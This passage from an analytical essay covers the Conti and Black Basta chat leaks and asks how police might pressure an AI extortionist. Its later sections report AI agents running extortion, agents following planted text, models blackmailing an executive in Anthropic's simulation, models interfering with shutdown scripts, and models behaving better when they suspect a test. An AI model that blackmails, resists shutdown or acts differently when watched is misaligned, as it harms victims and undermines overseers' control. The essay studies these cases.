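Police pressure added to the disorder. After the Emotet takedown, everyone had to choose new nicknames and passwords, and after some break-ins the leaders dismissed low-level staff as a precaution. When police arrested Alla Witte, a 55-year-old Latvian programmer who had become a motherly figure to younger members, the leaders discussed paying for her lawyer. One manager suggested buying information about the case from the lawyer behind her back.

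Conti kept attacking and naming new victims after the leak, but its income fell. Lawyers and negotiators told ProPublica that most victims stopped paying after the statement, because Conti might have ties to the FSB, which was already under US sanctions, and because paying a pro-Russian group looked bad. AdvIntel's claim that payments almost stopped is slightly too strong, since one Canadian firm said it had paid Conti on behalf of about a dozen victims after the war began. The leak probably also made victims more cautious, because some messages suggested contacts with the FSB, but it came only two days after the statement, so nobody can separate the two effects.

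Conti's sites closed on 19 May 2022. AdvIntel believed that Conti's leaders had already moved their people into smaller groups, and had attacked Costa Rica's government that spring mainly to make Conti look active during the move. According to the US Department of Justice, Lytvynenko, one of Conti's developers, kept working in ransomware after the group ended, until police arrested him.

The leak may have helped prosecutors more than it hurt Conti's members at the time. In September 2023 the United States unsealed charges against nine people over TrickBot and Conti (Wired-Gov, *Russian ransomware group hit with new sanctions*, 2023), but officials did not say how much of the evidence came from the chats. Identifying Conti's overall leader, Stern, took longer. In 2025 another anonymous leaker, GangExposed, named him as Vitaly Kovalev, and German police later backed this up (Apostol, *Notorious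 Conti and Trickbot Ransomware Operators Exposed in Massive Data Leak*, 2025).

### The Black Basta leaks of 2025

Black Basta was one of the groups that Conti's members joined. German prosecutors say it extorted hundreds of millions of euros from about 600 companies and public bodies between March 2022 and February 2025, according to SITA's *Polícia zasiahla proti kyberpirátskej skupine Black Basta*.

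On 11 February 2025, someone using the name ExploitWhispers published Black Basta's internal chats from September 2023 to September 2024. Intel 471 counted 197,000 messages from 80 chatrooms in the leak (republished in Dissent, 2025, *Black Basta exposed*).

ExploitWhispers claimed to be punishing the group for attacking Russian banks, and accused its leader of caring more about his own profits than about the group. ExploitWhispers has not been publicly identified. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked* thought the leaker was probably a member of a partner team with access to the chats. Intel 471 could not confirm any attack on a Russian bank. But in October 2023 the group knowingly went ahead with an attack on a South Korean car parts company, although many of the machines reportedly belonged to the company's Russian office. The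 complaint about Russian victims may have been sincere or a cover for a quarrel about money.

ExploitWhispers' leaks probably finished off Black Basta when it was already falling apart, although The Hacker News' *Black Basta Ransomware Leader Added to EU Most Wanted* (2026) attributes the group's apparent end to them. Black Basta had listed its last victim on 11 January, a month before the leak. The security company PRODAFT, quoted by Security Affairs, blamed internal conflicts and members who took ransoms without supplying working decryption tools. Some members apparently moved to another group, Cactus, where researchers saw the same remote access tool in use.

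The leak did more damage to the group's leader. One of his aliases was Tramp, and since August 2022 the US government had been offering up to $10 million for information about Tramp and four other Conti members. LeMagIT published his name, Oleg Nefedov, in March 2025, and German authorities confirmed it in January 2026, according to LeMagIT's *Ransomware : le leader de Black Basta, Oleg Nefedov, est officiellement recherché*. By then the police had also searched the homes of three other suspects in Ukraine. Nefedov is thought to be in Russia. Armenian police arrested him in 2024, but he said Moscow got him out.

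In both cases a person with a grievance did the damage, and the authorities played little part. They can encourage such people with rewards or by setting partners against each other, as the police did with LockBit. The ALPHV exit scam shows that criminals also cheat each other with little outside prompting.

### What an AI would lack

The human cases suggest that an AI would be much harder to pressure than Conti was. It has no body to arrest, no partners whose trust it needs and no tired staff, and its copies have less reason to betray each other. Some of these reasons are more convincing than others, and no real case of AI extortion has tested the conclusion.

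Police clearly cannot imprison software. Threats also work partly because people remember them and worry for months, as a LockBit affiliate would after finding his name in a police message. A new copy of an AI would know about a threat only if someone had trained the model on it or an earlier copy had left a note. Police could still frighten the people behind an AI, such as JadePuffer's owner.

An AI would also be less vulnerable to attacks on its reputation, though this is a weaker advantage. An AI that does the affiliates' work itself does not need their trust, so police could not damage it as they damaged LockBit, by embarrassing its leader. Losing trust does hurt human criminals. Meurs and colleagues cite a study of a darknet market takedown, after which most of the sellers who moved to a new site started again without their old reputations. But an extortionist also needs victims to believe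 that paying will work. JadePuffer lost its decryption key, and police could publicise such failures as they publicised LockBit's broken promises. The warning might be even more effective against an AI, since copies of one program would tend to make the same mistake with every victim.

Human criminals and AI agents seem to differ most in fatigue. An agent can answer victims at any hour, while Conti's managers complained that their staff sometimes left victims waiting for half a day. However, agents make errors that an experienced ransomware criminal would hardly make, such as forgetting to store the only key to a victim's data, which is what the criminal is selling. Agents can also lose track of earlier instructions during long tasks. An AI might therefore avoid lapses like Conti's forgotten bills but make worse mistakes.

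The hardest part to judge is whether copies of an AI model would betray each other. A $10 million reward would tempt a ransomware affiliate, but a copy of a model has no family to support and no separate future to spend the money on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without being told to, but that is little evidence of whether one copy would expose the rest if investigators asked.

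Investigators may not need a traitor. ALPHV questioned the FBI's informant before giving him a login. If copies of an AI accept any message that appears to come from another copy, police could join their conversation with much less effort. JadePuffer's agent also acted on text that someone had planted for it to find.

### Where an AI would be easier to press

People an AI hired to sign papers or collect cash would have the usual reasons to talk to the police. An accomplice may feel some loyalty to friends, as Conti's members did to Witte, but he seems unlikely to go to prison to protect an AI unless it could blackmail him.

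If police seized a machine with the AI model on it, they could study the model in ways they can't study a person. They would have its weights, the numbers that hold everything it learned in training, so they could run their own copy in a closed environment and test hundreds of times how it responds to a decoy, a false message or an offer. Conti's programmers might not all have fallen for the same trick, but copies of one model may share a flaw, so a trick that worked in the laboratory could work on every copy until someone changed the model or its instructions.

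Such tests could mislead if the model recognised them. In the 2025 simulation in which models threatened an executive, Anthropic's own model did so more often when it wrote that it believed the situation was real. A copy of the extortionist might likewise behave better in a police laboratory than outside it.

### Threats and bargains

Authorities could threaten to shut down an AI that valued its continued running. The evidence that current models value this is mixed. In Anthropic's simulation, some models resorted to blackmail when their goal conflicted with the simulated company's plans, even though they did not face replacement. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down, in some cases after being told to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models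 they tested stopped doing this when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. These models may have been trying to finish their work rather than to survive for its own sake.

An AI that only wants to finish a task has no reason to fear a threat to shut down one machine if another copy can finish the task. Threatening every copy would be more serious, but the police would have to be able to reach them all, and then they would have little need to threaten. A threat might also prompt the AI to publish its stolen data or move to other machines before the shutdown, much as the FBI's takeover provoked ALPHV's administrator to retaliate.

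The authorities could instead offer the AI a bargain, such as letting it keep running under supervision in return for decryption keys and the locations of its other copies. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, partly because an AI with something to lose would have a reason to cooperate with people. Their proposal concerns AI systems in general and would need new law.

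Prosecutors already make such bargains with human criminals, who plead guilty in the hope of a shorter sentence. The defendant is usually in custody, and a judge oversees the agreement. An AI would have no court to turn to if the authorities switched it off after getting the keys. The authorities could not be sure that it had handed over every copy of the stolen data, just as LockBit's victims could not be sure when they paid. An agreement with one copy of the AI might not bind the others, and a generous offer could show other AI systems that extortion can earn them protection.
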